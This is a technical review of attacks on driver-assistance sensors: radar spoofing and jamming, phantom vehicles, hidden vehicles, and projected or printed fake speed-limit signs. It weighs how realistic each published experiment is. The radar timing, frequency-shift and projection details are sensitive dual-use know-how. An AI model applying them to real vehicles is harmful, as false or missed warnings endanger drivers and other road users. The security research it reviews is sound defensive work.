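# Spoofed sensors and misleading warnings in driver assistance systems: the attacks, the drivers' responses and the defences

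## How a car turns sensor readings into warnings

Advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS) are electronics that warn a car's driver or briefly brake, steer or hold speed, while the driver stays responsible. Their warnings include the blind-spot warning, which signals that another vehicle is beside or just behind the car, where the mirrors may not show it. A forward collision warning means the car is approaching something ahead too fast. A speed alert uses map data, a camera that reads signs, or both to display the speed limit or warn that the car is exceeding it.

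Driver assistance systems depend on sensors, which can do little to verify the source of the radio waves or light they receive. Someone who alters those signals can make a warning appear without cause, come late or not come at all. The driver may then have a few seconds to decide whether to trust the warning or what they see.

### What radar and cameras measure

A radar sends out radio waves and uses their echoes to measure an object's distance, its direction and how fast the distance is changing. Cars usually use frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radar, which measures distance from the frequency difference between the sent and returned signals. Radar works in the dark and in most weather, but it detects shape only crudely and cannot read signs.

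A camera records brightness and colour across a grid of pixels. Software infers distance and speed, for example from an object's apparent size and how that size changes between images, because the camera measures neither directly. The software can also use the images to distinguish a lorry from a bridge, find lane markings and read the number on a sign. Glare, dirt and darkness degrade the images.

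Blind-spot warning usually relies on radar at the rear corners of the car, although some manufacturers use cameras or ultrasonic sensors. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of self-driving cars, ground robots and drones, lists blind-spot warning and automatic emergency braking among the functions that rely on radar. Forward collision warning uses a forward-facing camera with a radar, according to *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which also cites Tesla's Autopilot and Subaru's EyeSight as systems centred on cameras.

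Speed alerts draw on more varied sources. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets technical requirements for them, treats a camera combined with satellite positioning and up-to-date digital maps as the state of the art. Under the regulation, a real numerical sign at the roadside takes precedence over any other information in the car. This rule is sensible because maps go out of date and roadworks bring temporary limits, but it also means a forged sign can override a correct map. The regulation addresses vandalised and manipulated signs by stating that the driver always remains responsible for obeying the traffic rules.

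### From an echo to a warning

Suppose a car travelling at 50 mph is 60 metres behind another doing 30 mph. The radar's signal travels the 120 metres there and back in 0.4 millionths of a second. From the echo, the sensor calculates that something reflective is 60 metres straight ahead and getting closer at about 9 metres per second.

Detection software then classifies those numbers as coming from an object that matters or from clutter such as a manhole cover. Next, a tracking filter combines successive noisy measurements into one estimate of where an object is and how fast it is moving. The filter usually discards a reflection that appears once and vanishes. Many cars also use sensor fusion, which combines several sensors' readings into one picture of the surroundings, so that the radar's distance to an object is matched with the camera's identification of it as a car. The order of these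 steps varies between manufacturers.

An alert rule now compares the estimate with a threshold. For forward collision warning the usual quantity is time to collision, the gap to the object ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing:

time to collision = 60 m ÷ 8.9 m/s ≈ 6.7 seconds

In the system that Chen and colleagues simulated, the car warns the driver when time to collision drops below the driver's reaction time, set at 2.5 seconds, plus the time needed to brake to a standstill. If the driver brakes at 6 metres per second squared (a value chosen here for illustration), stopping from 50 mph takes 3.7 seconds. The threshold is then 6.2 seconds, and the car issues the warning when the gap has shrunk to about 56 metres. The rule is cautious because it allows for a full stop even though the car ahead is still moving. Manufacturers set their own thresholds, and a production car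 may well warn later.

The warning reaches the driver as a light, a sound or a vibration. In its safety ratings, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2024) gives credit for a forward collision warning only if it combines a visual and an auditory signal. For a blind-spot warning, a light in the side mirror or on the windscreen pillar is enough until the driver switches on the indicator. The car must then escalate the light, for instance by flashing it, or add a second kind of signal.

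The last step in the process is the driver's response. Wang, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *A simulator study assessing the effectiveness of training and warning systems*, describe the driver's part in terms of situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A tone helps only with noticing, so the driver still has to find out what it refers to and judge what the other vehicle will do.

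An attack can fail anywhere along this chain. Zhang and colleagues stress that fooling one component does not guarantee harm, because the error must survive fusion and the later software to change how the car behaves. Their example is a fake vehicle created by spoofing lidar, a laser scanner common on self-driving cars. It is still difficult to place the fake within five metres of a modern sensor, close enough to cause hard braking directly. A fake at medium range that persists over many readings is more practical, because the tracking and prediction software can project its path and wrongly predict a collision.

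### Automation levels and the driver's task

Studies of these attacks use cars with different degrees of automation. The standard scale, SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving. At Level 1 a system continuously handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both. The driver must watch the road throughout at either level. A Level 3 system drives without continuous supervision under specific conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over when prompted.

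Sekadakis, Ziakopoulos and Yannis (2026), in *Advances in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving technologies*, write that Level 3 cars are beginning to appear on European roads. According to NHTSA's *Driver Assistance Technologies*, a guide for car buyers, US consumers cannot yet buy one.

The automation level depends on which feature is engaged, so a car can change levels during a trip. SAE's scale excludes warnings and momentary emergency braking because they don't change the driver's role. NHTSA lists them under Level 0, which also leaves the driver's role unchanged.

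What the driver is doing when a false reading occurs therefore depends on the level of automation. At Level 0, a false collision warning reaches a driver who is already steering and controlling the speed. At Level 2, the reading may also make the car slow down by itself, and the driver who must correct this has been supervising instead of driving. At Level 3, the driver may not have been watching the road, so reaction times from Level 3 studies are weak evidence of how fast a Level 0 driver responds to a beep.

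Many drivers are also unsure what their systems can do. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites a study in which 27 to 79 percent of consumers, depending on the technology, misunderstood the limits of their cars' crash avoidance systems.

### Where an attacker can act

Spoofing means sending a sensor a false signal that it processes as real. Jamming means overwhelming a sensor with noise or light so that it detects little or nothing. A phantom is an object or sign that the system detects although it is not physically there. Attackers can also bypass the sensors and attack the software or messages that come after them.

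| Point of attack | What the attacker alters | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Physical scene | The look of the road or of another vehicle, with a patch, projection or reflective object | Presence somewhere on the target's route |
| Sensor's signal | The radio waves or light arriving at the radar or camera | Equipment within range, usually with a clear line to the sensor |
| Software | Detection, the alert rule or the display | A flaw within reach of a wireless link, a compromised update or supplier, or time with the car |
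| In-car network | Messages between sensors, control units and dashboard | A physical port, or control of a unit already on the network |
| Radio messages | Reports from other vehicles or roadside equipment | A transmitter within range and, where receivers check, valid credentials |
| Roadside signs | The limit or hazard on display | The sign itself, or the system that controls an electronic one |

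An attacker can target the scene, the signal or a printed sign without breaking into a computer, but may need to prepare. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker puts a patch on the road or the back of the vehicle ahead, having learned how the target system works by taking apart a rented or purchased car of the same model or reading open-source code. For radar, Zhang and colleagues distinguish attackers who know the waveform in advance from those who estimate it by observing the radar's transmissions.

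*Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026) lists many ways into a car's software: cellular, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth connections, the infotainment system with its third-party apps, the diagnostic and USB ports, and code from suppliers. It singles out remote software updates as a high-value target because one compromised update could affect a whole fleet.

Connected cars also receive information by radio. *Evaluating Vulnerabilities of Connected Vehicles Under Cyber Attacks by Attack-Defense Tree* (2025) models vehicles and roadside units that carry sensors and exchange what they detect. Certificates restrict who can take part. *Smart Car Privacy* (2025) describes a roadside unit that checks a vehicle's certificate against a list of revoked ones before it answers a request. An attacker with only a transmitter would fail such a check, but one with a stolen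 certificate might pass until someone revokes it.

A multi-layered attack is one that falsifies more than one input or acts at more than one stage between the road and the driver.

Researchers have not studied these points equally. The largest group of attacks tabulated in *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025) targets lidar, cameras and radar, although the table leaves out studies concerned only with vehicle radio networks. Most of the flaws found in whole cars are elsewhere. Of the 649 exploitable vulnerabilities confirmed in *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2026), 37.8 percent were in the manufacturers' cloud platforms and 32.0 percent were in infotainment systems. The amount of research on sensor spoofing is therefore a poor guide to which route a real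 attacker would choose.

### Wrong alerts and conflicting warnings

Whatever the route, the result for the driver is one of three errors: a false alarm, when the system warns of a hazard that does not exist; a missed alert, when it fails to warn of a real hazard; or a wrong value, when the display works normally but shows incorrect information, such as a limit of 80 on a road where the limit is 50. A late alert counts as missed until it sounds. In the example above, a radar that overstated the gap by 15 metres would delay the warning by 1.7 seconds, until the true gap was about 41 metres.

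Drivers can notice some of these errors because they produce a conflicting warning, one that disagrees with another warning, with the instruments or with what the driver can see. For example, a collision warning may sound while the dashboard's picture of the traffic shows an empty lane. Under the European Commission's rules, a speed warning compares the speedometer reading with the "perceived speed limit", meaning the limit the car has determined. If a forged sign lowers that figure, the warning can go off while the speedometer shows a legal speed. A blind-spot light may also be on when the driver glances over their shoulder and finds nobody there.

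A missed alert often gives the driver no reason to look twice, because the warning light in the mirror stays dark, just as it does when the lane is empty.

### How close the evidence comes to a car on the road

Published experiments differ greatly in how much of a real car they involve, and some are run entirely in computer simulation. Chen and colleagues connected OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance program, to a simulated road and wrote errors directly into the output of its image-recognition network. They took the size of the errors from earlier work on patches. Their experiment can show what happens after a patch misleads the network, but not how often patches do so, and they note that only some do.

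A bench test uses a real sensor or control unit in a laboratory, where distance and angle stay fixed. Mounting the sensor on a moving car adds vibration and changes in light and angle, but the researchers may still process its readings with their own software. Only an unmodified production car includes the manufacturer's tracking, fusion and alert rules, and a result from one car model may not apply to another.

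The 2026 study by Wang and colleagues belongs at this last level. Most of the vulnerabilities it covers came from eight competitions in China, involving 48 vehicles from 19 manufacturers. Teams first worked on a car they had legitimate access to, then had to repeat the attack on a second car of the same model without that access.

Studies of drivers need a separate measure of realism, because they can test real people with artificial hardware. In the 2024 experiment by Wang and colleagues, 32 people aged 18 to 26 sat in a complete Ford Fusion surrounded by screens. They could react naturally to a false siren or warning light, but they knew they were in a simulator and could not get hurt.

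There is little evidence of attacks outside research. The same 2024 paper calls real-world cyberattacks on vehicles "relatively rare" and says their frequency is not well documented. Its examples are demonstrations by researchers, including attacks on a Jeep Cherokee in 2015 and on a Mitsubishi Outlander, through its Wi-Fi and mobile app, in 2016. Neither attack involved a radar or a camera. The 649 vulnerabilities of 2026 also came from competitions and researchers' reports, so they show what is possible in cars on sale but not what criminals have done. Sensor attacks would be especially easy to overlook. A driver who gets a warning about a vehicle that isn't there can't tell an attack from an ordinary fault, and an investigator may not be able to either unless the car stores the raw sensor data.

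## False and missing vehicles on radar

A false signal with the right frequency and timing can make an FMCW radar report a vehicle on an empty road or show a real one in the wrong place. Researchers have published such attacks since at least 2014. Most of the attacks targeted development kits or laboratory radios, and only one of the experiments described below used the radar of an unmodified production car.

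### From a frequency sweep to a distance

The radar transmits a radio wave whose frequency rises at a steady rate for tens of microseconds (millionths of a second), then drops back and starts again. Each rise is called a sweep, or chirp. The radar sends sweeps in batches called frames and takes one set of measurements from each frame. A frame usually has 256 sweeps, according to *MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023).

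Objects reflect part of each sweep, and the echo returns while the sweep is still rising, so the radar is by then transmitting at a higher frequency than the echo's. The radar mixes the two signals to produce a steady tone at the difference between their frequencies, called the beat frequency. A more distant object returns its echo later, when the sweep has risen further, so its beat frequency is higher.

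An object at distance R returns its echo after 2R/c seconds, where c is the speed of light. If the sweep rises with slope S, it climbs by S × 2R/c in that time, and this climb is the beat frequency f_b. Solving for the distance gives

R = c·f_b / (2S)

The car in the earlier example is 60 metres ahead, so its echo arrives after 0.4 microseconds. With a slope of 30 MHz per microsecond, the sweep climbs 12 MHz in that time. The formula converts 12 MHz back into 60 metres.

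Several objects produce several tones. The radar separates the tones with a Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into its component frequencies. Two objects merge into one if they are closer together than c/(2B), where c is the speed of light and B is the full span of frequencies that the sweep covers. With a span of 1 GHz, the radar can separate objects 15 centimetres apart, but with a span of 25 MHz they must be at least 6 metres apart. Some of the experiments below used spans close to 25 MHz because of equipment limits.

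### Velocity, direction and the detection threshold

Distance changes far too little from one sweep to the next to reveal speed. A car closing at 8.9 metres per second moves less than 0.2 millimetres in 20 microseconds. The radar therefore compares the phase of successive echoes, meaning the point that the wave has reached in its cycle. At 77 GHz, a usual frequency for car radar, one full cycle is only 3.9 millimetres long. The echo's round trip shortens by 0.36 millimetres between sweeps, which shifts the phase by about 33 degrees. The velocity follows from

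v = λ·Δφ / (4π·T)

where λ is the wavelength, Δφ the phase shift in radians and T the time from one sweep to the next.

Direction also comes from phase, but across antennas instead of across sweeps. Ordean and Garcia (2022), in *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing*, describe the simplest case, with two receiving antennas side by side. An echo from straight ahead reaches both at the same moment. An echo from one side travels slightly farther to the second antenna and arrives with a different phase. If the antennas are a distance l apart, the angle is

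θ = arcsin(λ·Δφ / (2π·l))

Extra antennas make a radar's estimate of angle more precise. *Radar-Inertial Odometry For Computationally Constrained Aerial Navigation* (2026), a paper on drones, notes that small, inexpensive FMCW radars measure distance and velocity more precisely than angle. Most attackers have also found distance and velocity easier to falsify than angle.

The radar now has a grid of distances and velocities with a signal strength in every cell, and it must separate vehicles from clutter. Car radars compare each cell with a threshold set from the strength of its neighbours, a method called constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection. A fixed threshold would fail because a wet road or a guard rail raises the background in some places and not in others. A cell that exceeds its threshold becomes a detection, and the software groups neighbouring detections into one object.

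### Why timing is the main difficulty

Suppose an attacker sends the radar a copy of its own sweep, and the copy arrives 0.1 microseconds later than the genuine echo. In that time the sweep climbs another 3 MHz, so the beat frequency is 3 MHz higher and the apparent distance grows:

extra distance = c × 3 MHz ÷ (2 × 30 MHz per microsecond) = 15 m

The car is 60 metres away, but the radar shows it at 75 metres. In the earlier collision example, an error of this size delayed the warning by 1.7 seconds.

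The attack is hard to control because small timing errors move the false car noticeably. An error of one microsecond shifts it by 150 metres, so an attacker who wants it within 1.5 metres of a chosen spot must time the signal to within a hundredth of a microsecond. The attacker has no connection to the radar's clock and may be in another moving car. Hunt and colleagues calculate that an error of 20 nanoseconds (0.02 microseconds) puts the false car 3 metres from the intended spot. If the error also varies from frame to frame, the false car jumps about, and a tracking filter may discard it.

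A badly timed signal may have no effect. According to Hunt and colleagues, car radars filter out beat frequencies above roughly 10 to 20 MHz. With the slope used here and a limit of 20 MHz, the radar filters out any copy that lags its sweep by more than two-thirds of a microsecond. The radar is also idle most of the time. In an example from Ordean and Garcia, a 200-millisecond frame contains only 2.56 milliseconds of sweeps, about 1.3 percent.

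Delay is also limited because it can only make an object look farther away. If a device 40 metres from the radar repeated the sweep instantly, the phantom would appear at 40 metres, and any delay would push it back. To make the phantom appear nearer than the device, the attacker must predict the next sweep and transmit early. Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *Who is in Control?*, because their receiver would need one to three microseconds to recognise a sweep, enough to push a phantom back by 150 to 450 metres. They therefore listened to one frame and transmitted during a later one.

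An attacker with a modest transmitter can overpower the radar echo from a distant car. The echo weakens on the way out and again on the way back, so its strength falls with the fourth power of the distance, while the attacker's signal travels only one way and falls with the square. The attacker's advantage shrinks quickly as the car gets closer to the radar.

### Adding, hiding and moving a vehicle

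*RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, a 2025 survey, divides attacks on car radar into jamming and spoofing, and includes spoofing with physical objects as well as transmitted signals. For example, an attacker could place specially made reflective patches in the scene, but Hunt and colleagues point out that these patches must suit the particular radar and surroundings and cannot make a phantom object move on command.

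An attacker can make a false vehicle appear on radar by transmitting a copy of the radar's sweep, with a delay that matches the desired distance and a phase pattern that matches the desired velocity.

An attacker can hide a real car by raising the radar's detection threshold, which depends on the signal strength in neighbouring cells. The attacker spreads a false signal over the cells around the car until the car no longer stands out. The car's echo still reaches the radar, but the software treats it as clutter. Hunt and colleagues expect a check on the overall noise level to miss this attack, because the extra signal is concentrated around one target.

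To move a vehicle on the radar, the attacker hides the real one and adds a false one elsewhere at the same time. The radar then shows the expected number of cars, but one appears in the wrong place or at the wrong speed.

Sun and colleagues shifted a real obstacle sideways in 2020, and Ordean and Garcia removed real objects with noise in 2022, so Hunt and colleagues' later claim to be the first to hide or move vehicles on an FMCW radar is too strong. In the 2022 experiment, a threshold method that averaged the neighbouring cells lost every real object, while one that ranked them by strength still found a highly reflective test target.

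### The 2016 tests on a Tesla

Jamming, the crudest attack, needs no precise timing. In *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Yan, Xu and Liu jammed the forward radar of a Tesla Model S. They drove the car to within 2 to 3 metres of a cart loaded with laboratory equipment, which the dashboard displayed as a car. The displayed car vanished as soon as they transmitted interference in the radar's frequency band, and came back when they stopped. They repeated this many times, with different waveforms and with Autopilot on and off, and always got the same result.

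Spoofing worked much less well. The team imitated the radar's sweeps but expected to miss the short periods when the radar was active. While varying the slope of their signal, they "happened to observe" the displayed car moving periodically nearer and farther, but they could not place it at a chosen distance.

This is the only test here in which a false radar signal passed through a manufacturer's own software and changed what a driver could see. The conditions were easy for the attackers because the car was parked, the transmitter was almost within touching distance and the equipment was professional. The paper describes the effect on the traffic display but not whether a collision warning would have failed. The car was a Tesla from 2016, so the result is also weak evidence about cars with newer sensors and software.

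Jamming has a drawback for the attacker, because a radar that suddenly detects nothing is obviously faulty. A car could respond by telling the driver that the system is unavailable. Yan and colleagues report only that the displayed car disappeared, and they mention no fault message.

The same team also attacked ultrasonic parking sensors, which use sound to measure distances of up to about 2 metres. They made real obstacles disappear from the displays of production cars and false ones appear. They did not test ultrasonic blind-spot systems.

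### Making distance and velocity agree

The first experiments on FMCW radar changed little beyond a distance reading. Sun and colleagues describe a 2014 attack that ran through a cable at 2.4 GHz, far below the frequencies of car radar. The 2025 survey also lists an attack that used a cheap copy of a radar chip and falsified only distance.

If an attacker fakes only the distance of a phantom vehicle, its distance and speed readings will conflict. The distance may shrink by 10 metres every second while the phase of the echoes indicates that the phantom is standing still relative to the car. Radar measures distance and speed separately, so simple software could detect the conflict and reject the phantom.

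Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, falsified distance and velocity together, using the delay of each false sweep to set the distance and its phase to set the velocity. In one scenario, the radar showed a car 60 metres ahead braking at 10 metres per second squared until the gap closed about 3.5 seconds later. In the other, a car that was keeping its distance seemed to accelerate away. They ran each scenario 15 times, and the measured velocities stayed very close to the intended ones. The distances and velocities were also consistent with each other, as they would be for a real car.

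This was a bench test in which two 15-metre cables connected the attacker to the radar. Both were software-defined radios, which can be programmed to act as different devices. They worked at about 1 GHz, and their narrow frequency sweep could only separate objects more than 5 metres apart. The attacker knew the radar's settings and the true distance in advance. The cables also eliminated the reflections from the road and other cars that a real radar receives. The experiment confirms that hardware can falsify distance and velocity together, but it did not test whether an attacker could do this from a moving car.

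### Sending false detections to driving software

Sun and colleagues tested how Baidu Apollo, an open-source program for self-driving cars, would respond to the false detections. They mounted a 60 GHz radar module on the roof of a Lincoln MKZ, drove the car at about 10 mph in an open parking lot and attacked the radar wirelessly from the roadside. They then passed the radar's output to Apollo.

They built five scenarios:

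- The car waits at a red light. With a phantom 13 metres ahead, the software keeps it there after the light turns green.
- A phantom appears 27 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h and comes closer. The software brakes hard.
- A phantom approaches from 40 metres in the car's own lane, and the software plans a lane change.
- The attackers first provoke a lane change, then make a real vehicle in the new lane appear to be outside it.
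- A phantom makes the car slow down and then vanishes. As the car speeds up again, the attackers shift a real stationary obstacle out of its apparent path.

The last two scenarios require control over an object's apparent direction. The attackers sent related signals from two transmitters at different angles, which made the radar report a single object at an angle between them. In the fifth scenario, they shifted the obstacle's apparent position by 6 degrees at 40 metres, which is about 4 metres sideways, or roughly one lane.

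The attack worked up to 26 metres from the car and only within about 10 degrees of the direction the radar was pointing. Sun and colleagues say a better antenna would extend the range. They assumed that the attackers knew the radar's type and settings.

Sun and colleagues gave a method for falsifying velocity, but Komissarov and Wool later objected that the road scenarios imitated the motion of phantom vehicles by changing their distance from one moment to the next. Comparing those changes with the measured velocity could expose the phantoms.

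The radio part of this experiment is fairly realistic, because a real signal crossed open air to a radar on a moving car. The driving part is less realistic, because the radar was not the Lincoln's own and Apollo made its decisions from recorded or relayed detections, with no hazard on the road. Some scenarios used speeds of 30 mph and 50 km/h, but the field tests were run at 10 mph, so the faster sequences presumably existed only in software. Apollo also drives the car itself, so its reactions do not show when a driver assistance system would warn a person.

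Ordean and Garcia moved to the 77 GHz band, which many production radars use. They placed two stationary reference radars 4 metres apart, both of a type that the industry uses for calibration and testing, and used one to attack the other. The attacking radar sent sweeps at a slightly different interval from the victim's, without synchronising, so some of them overlapped with the victim's listening periods. The overlap drifted over time, which made the phantom appear to move. This method does not need exact timing, but it gives the attacker less control over where the phantom goes.

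### Reflecting the radar's own signal

*mmSpoof* (Vennam, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes a device that avoids the timing problem. It receives the radar's signal, shifts its frequency slightly, amplifies it and sends it straight back, rather than transmitting a sweep of its own.

This works because the radar calculates distance from frequency and cannot tell a frequency shift from a delay. In the worked example, a false signal 3 MHz lower than the genuine echo looks 15 metres farther away, as if it had arrived 0.1 microseconds late. A signal 3 MHz higher looks 15 metres nearer. A delay could not make it look nearer, because the device would have to send the signal back before receiving it. The device also does not need to be synchronised with the radar, because its signal starts and stops with the radar's own.

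A frequency shift also changes the apparent velocity. A shift too small to affect distance much still alters the phase from sweep to sweep, so Vennam and colleagues could choose distance and velocity independently. They also adjusted the strength of the reflection, because a car 5 metres away should return a much stronger echo than one at 35 metres, and a phantom without that difference might look suspicious.

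For the road test, the researchers mounted a 24 GHz development radar on a car and their device on a tripod, and recorded the true distance with a laser scanner. The device added about 30 metres to the distance and 2 metres per second to the velocity. The paper reports median "success rates" of 98.23 percent for distance and 97.34 percent for velocity, but these figures measure accuracy, not the share of attempts that succeeded. The median distance error was about 1.8 percent, or about half a metre at 30 metres.

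This is stronger evidence than a bench test that sends the signal through a cable, because the radar was a commercial model, the signal travelled through the air and the radar was moving. However, the device stayed still, and the researchers read the radar's measurements directly instead of observing a car's tracking software or warnings. The device also had to estimate the slope and timing of the radar's sweeps to calculate the right shift. Changing those settings faster than the device could estimate them would make the shift wrong, which is the idea behind randomised sweeps.

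The device could not falsify direction, so a phantom always appeared in line with the device as seen from the radar, however near or far it seemed to be.

### When the attacker does not know the settings

Komissarov and Wool gave their attackers the radar's settings, as did Sun and colleagues. Someone attacking passing traffic would not have these settings, since manufacturers use different radars and a single radar may switch between modes.

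Hunt and colleagues built MadRadar to spoof radars whose signal settings the attacker doesn't know in advance. It estimates the slope of the radar's frequency sweeps, the interval between sweeps and the interval between frames, then predicts when the next frame will start. Six frames are enough for a usable estimate. MadRadar can then add, hide or move a vehicle in the radar's output.

The results come from two sources of quite different quality. In simulations of full-scale car radars, 90 percent of the successful attacks on a typical short-range radar put the phantom within 1.09 metres of the intended distance and 0.12 metres per second of the intended velocity. The mean distance error was 4.29 metres because a small share of attempts missed badly.

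The physical prototype ran at 1.5 GHz, about a fiftieth of the frequency of a modern car radar, because radios for the real band cost far more. In 100 trials, its mean errors were 7.53 metres in distance and 1.42 metres per second in speed. Much of the distance error came from the equipment, because the prototype radar could only separate objects that were at least about 6 metres apart.

The team also tested the prototype on the road. The attacker's car drove ahead at 13 metres per second, and the car with the victim radar followed at 4.5 metres per second. The lead car was pulling away, but the radar reported a vehicle approaching at about 12 metres per second and did not detect the real one. The radar showed the car's true position again only when the attack ended. In a separate test with a stationary radar and attacker, the prototype hid a car driving away at a distance of about 50 metres.

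These tests show convincingly that an attacker can learn a radar's settings by listening and use them within moments while both cars are moving. They don't establish that the method works at 77 GHz on a production radar, where timing and phase must be far more exact. Duke University's press release on the work, *Engineers Develop Hack to Make Automotive Radar Hallucinate*, opens with a hijacking that begins with a phantom car, and describes that scene as "firmly in the realm of science fiction" for now.

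### Choosing the direction of a phantom

*Angular Exploitation of FMCW Radars in Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Zhou and Yan, 2025) describes GhostRadar, a system that injects signals to make a false object appear at a chosen distance and angle. mmSpoof and MadRadar had not addressed angle. GhostRadar's mean errors were 0.45 metres in distance and 2.67 degrees in angle.

An error of 2.67 degrees moves the object about 1.9 metres sideways at 40 metres, enough to make its lane uncertain, but only 23 centimetres at 5 metres. Sun and colleagues and Ordean and Garcia had both reported some control over the angle of false targets, contrary to Xiao and colleagues' claim that existing attacks cannot create them at different angles. GhostRadar's contribution is better described as greater precision, which has so far been achieved only in a simulator that traces the paths of radio waves.

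The newest of these attacks therefore extends the earlier work in one respect, but it was tested under less realistic conditions. The table lists the experiments from least to most realistic.

| Study | Radar under attack | Conditions | Level of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Simulated radar | Simulated radio waves | Simulation |
| Komissarov and Wool | Software-defined radio at about 1 GHz | Cables, motion simulated | Bench test |
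| Ordean and Garcia | Reference radar at 77 GHz | Over the air at 4 metres, stationary | Bench test |
| Hunt and colleagues | Software-defined radio at 1.5 GHz | Over the air, both cars moving | Prototype sensor on a moving car |
| Sun and colleagues | Separate 60 GHz module on the roof | Over the air, car at about 10 mph | Real sensor on a moving car, with self-driving software |
| Vennam and colleagues | Development radar at 24 GHz | Over the air, radar moving and device still | Real sensor on a moving car |
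| Yan and colleagues | Forward radar of a Tesla Model S | Over the air at 2 to 3 metres, stationary | Production car |

### What the attacks could do to a blind-spot warning

The studies here attacked only the kind of sensor that blind-spot systems use, and none tested a production system. The trade publication All About Circuits writes that carmakers have long known about such attacks and have tested against them thoroughly. Those test results would be more informative than results from any prototype, but none of the studies reports them.

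The effects on the driver can still be worked out in principle. A false vehicle on the radar would switch on the warning light in the mirror when the next lane is empty, and the warning would escalate if the driver then used the indicator.

Direction matters more for a blind-spot warning than for a forward collision warning. An attacker in the next lane, 30 metres behind the target car and 3.5 metres to the side, is less than 7 degrees off the line straight back from the car. A device like the one in mmSpoof could make itself appear only 5 metres away, but still at that angle, so the phantom would be about 0.6 metres to the side, almost directly behind the car and outside its blind spot. To switch on the warning light, the attacker would have to drive at a wider angle, where a real car might trigger the warning anyway, or control the phantom's angle, as GhostRadar does in simulation.

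Distance errors also matter, because a blind-spot system covers an area only a few metres across. The MadRadar prototype's mean error of 7.53 metres would often put the phantom outside that area. In simulations of a short-range radar, the error for most attacks was about a metre, so the phantom would usually stay inside.

Hiding a vehicle would leave the light off while a car was alongside, but this may be the hardest effect to produce at such short range. In simulations by Hunt and colleagues, with the attacker 75 metres away, hiding worked only for vehicles beyond roughly 25 metres, because closer vehicles returned echoes stronger than the attacker's signal. An echo's strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so a car at 5 metres returns an echo 625 times as strong as the same car at 25 metres, and a distant attacker would need to overcome that difference. A transmitter on the hidden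 car would be as close to the radar as the car itself, so distance would protect the radar less.

Changing a vehicle's apparent position on radar could cause a missed warning or a false one. If the radar placed a car one lane farther out or several metres farther back than it really was, the warning would come late or not at all. If it placed a car from two lanes away in the adjacent lane, the warning light would come on unnecessarily. A false velocity could also matter in systems that warn of vehicles approaching quickly from behind. If an approaching car seemed to be dropping back, it might not trigger the alert until it was alongside.

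## False signs, phantom objects and blinded cameras

An attacker can mislead a camera by simpler means than a radar requires, because a picture of a speed limit sign may be enough. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers used projectors, screens and printed advertisements to make a commercial driver assistance unit display false speed limits and to make a Tesla brake on an empty road. Later attacks have also hidden objects from cameras or changed how far away the objects seem, but researchers have mostly tested these attacks on open-source software or on cameras that were not part of a car.

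### How a camera system recognises a sign

Many driver assistance cameras take about 30 images, or frames, per second. An object detector, usually a neural network, searches each frame for signs, vehicles and pedestrians. It outputs a box around each object it finds, a label such as "car" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software ignores objects that score below a threshold. Raising the threshold filters out more false objects but also makes the software miss more real ones. For a speed limit sign, the software must also read the number.

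The network learns from many images in which people have labelled the real objects, and it comes to associate each label with particular outlines, edges and patterns. A flat picture of a sign has the same outline and number as the real sign, so it can get a high score. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues argue in *Phantom of the ADAS* that this is not a bug that a manufacturer could easily patch, because nobody trained the detectors to tell real objects from fake ones. A driver would also consider whether the object is solid and whether a speed limit sign belongs in the middle of an advertisement.

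An image flashed briefly can pass as real because the software may need only a few frames to detect an object. At 30 frames per second, an image shown for 125 milliseconds appears in three or four frames. A manufacturer could require objects to stay in view for longer, but warnings about real objects would then come later, and a car travelling at 70 mph covers nearly 16 metres in half a second. The software could also miss a real sign that is visible only briefly, such as through a gap between two lorries.

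### A wrong speed limit

Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019), in *MobilBye*, tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on unit with a camera on the windscreen and a small display in front of the driver. It warns the driver but does not control the car. The team fitted it to a Renault Captur and drove at about 25 km/h towards a white screen showing projected speed limit signs. They varied the signs and the conditions:

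| What the team varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Diameter | The unit missed signs smaller than 16 cm and detected larger ones from roughly 5 to 16 metres away |
| Colour | Every colour scheme worked, including black and white |
| Outline | None of seven wrong shapes worked, among them a triangle, a hexagon and a star |
| Time of day | The attack worked at all hours, but best in the evening and at night |
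| Duration | 100 milliseconds was enough, and shorter projections failed |
| Number | 6 of 21 unusual speed limits produced a reading |

The unit apparently relied on the round outline and the number, not the colour. The team suspected that projections shorter than 100 milliseconds failed because of the camera's frame rate. Daylight made the attack harder by washing out the projection, so a brighter projector might work better.

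The paper concludes that the unit does not ignore incorrect speed limits, but the results for unusual numbers are less clear. The unit showed no reading for 15 of the 21 values, including 43, 150 and 200. It displayed 69 as 60, 71 as 70, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. These errors are still a problem for the driver, because the unit displayed implausible limits as ordinary ones.

In the final test, a drone carried the projector while the Renault drove through a city. The unit displayed a limit of 90 km/h on a road where the real limit was 30, so a speed alert based on that reading would not have warned a driver doing 50. The drive tested the sensor realistically, since the unit was an unmodified commercial product and the car was moving. The paper gives no success rate for the drone, and the team did not study how a driver would respond.

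In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) put the false sign in a printed advertisement. Their attacker would break into a printing house's computer and alter an advertisement for the side or back of a bus, without ever going near the target. They tested the same Mobileye model, and it accepted signs projected onto the leaves of a tree, which suggests that the unit did not check an object's surroundings.

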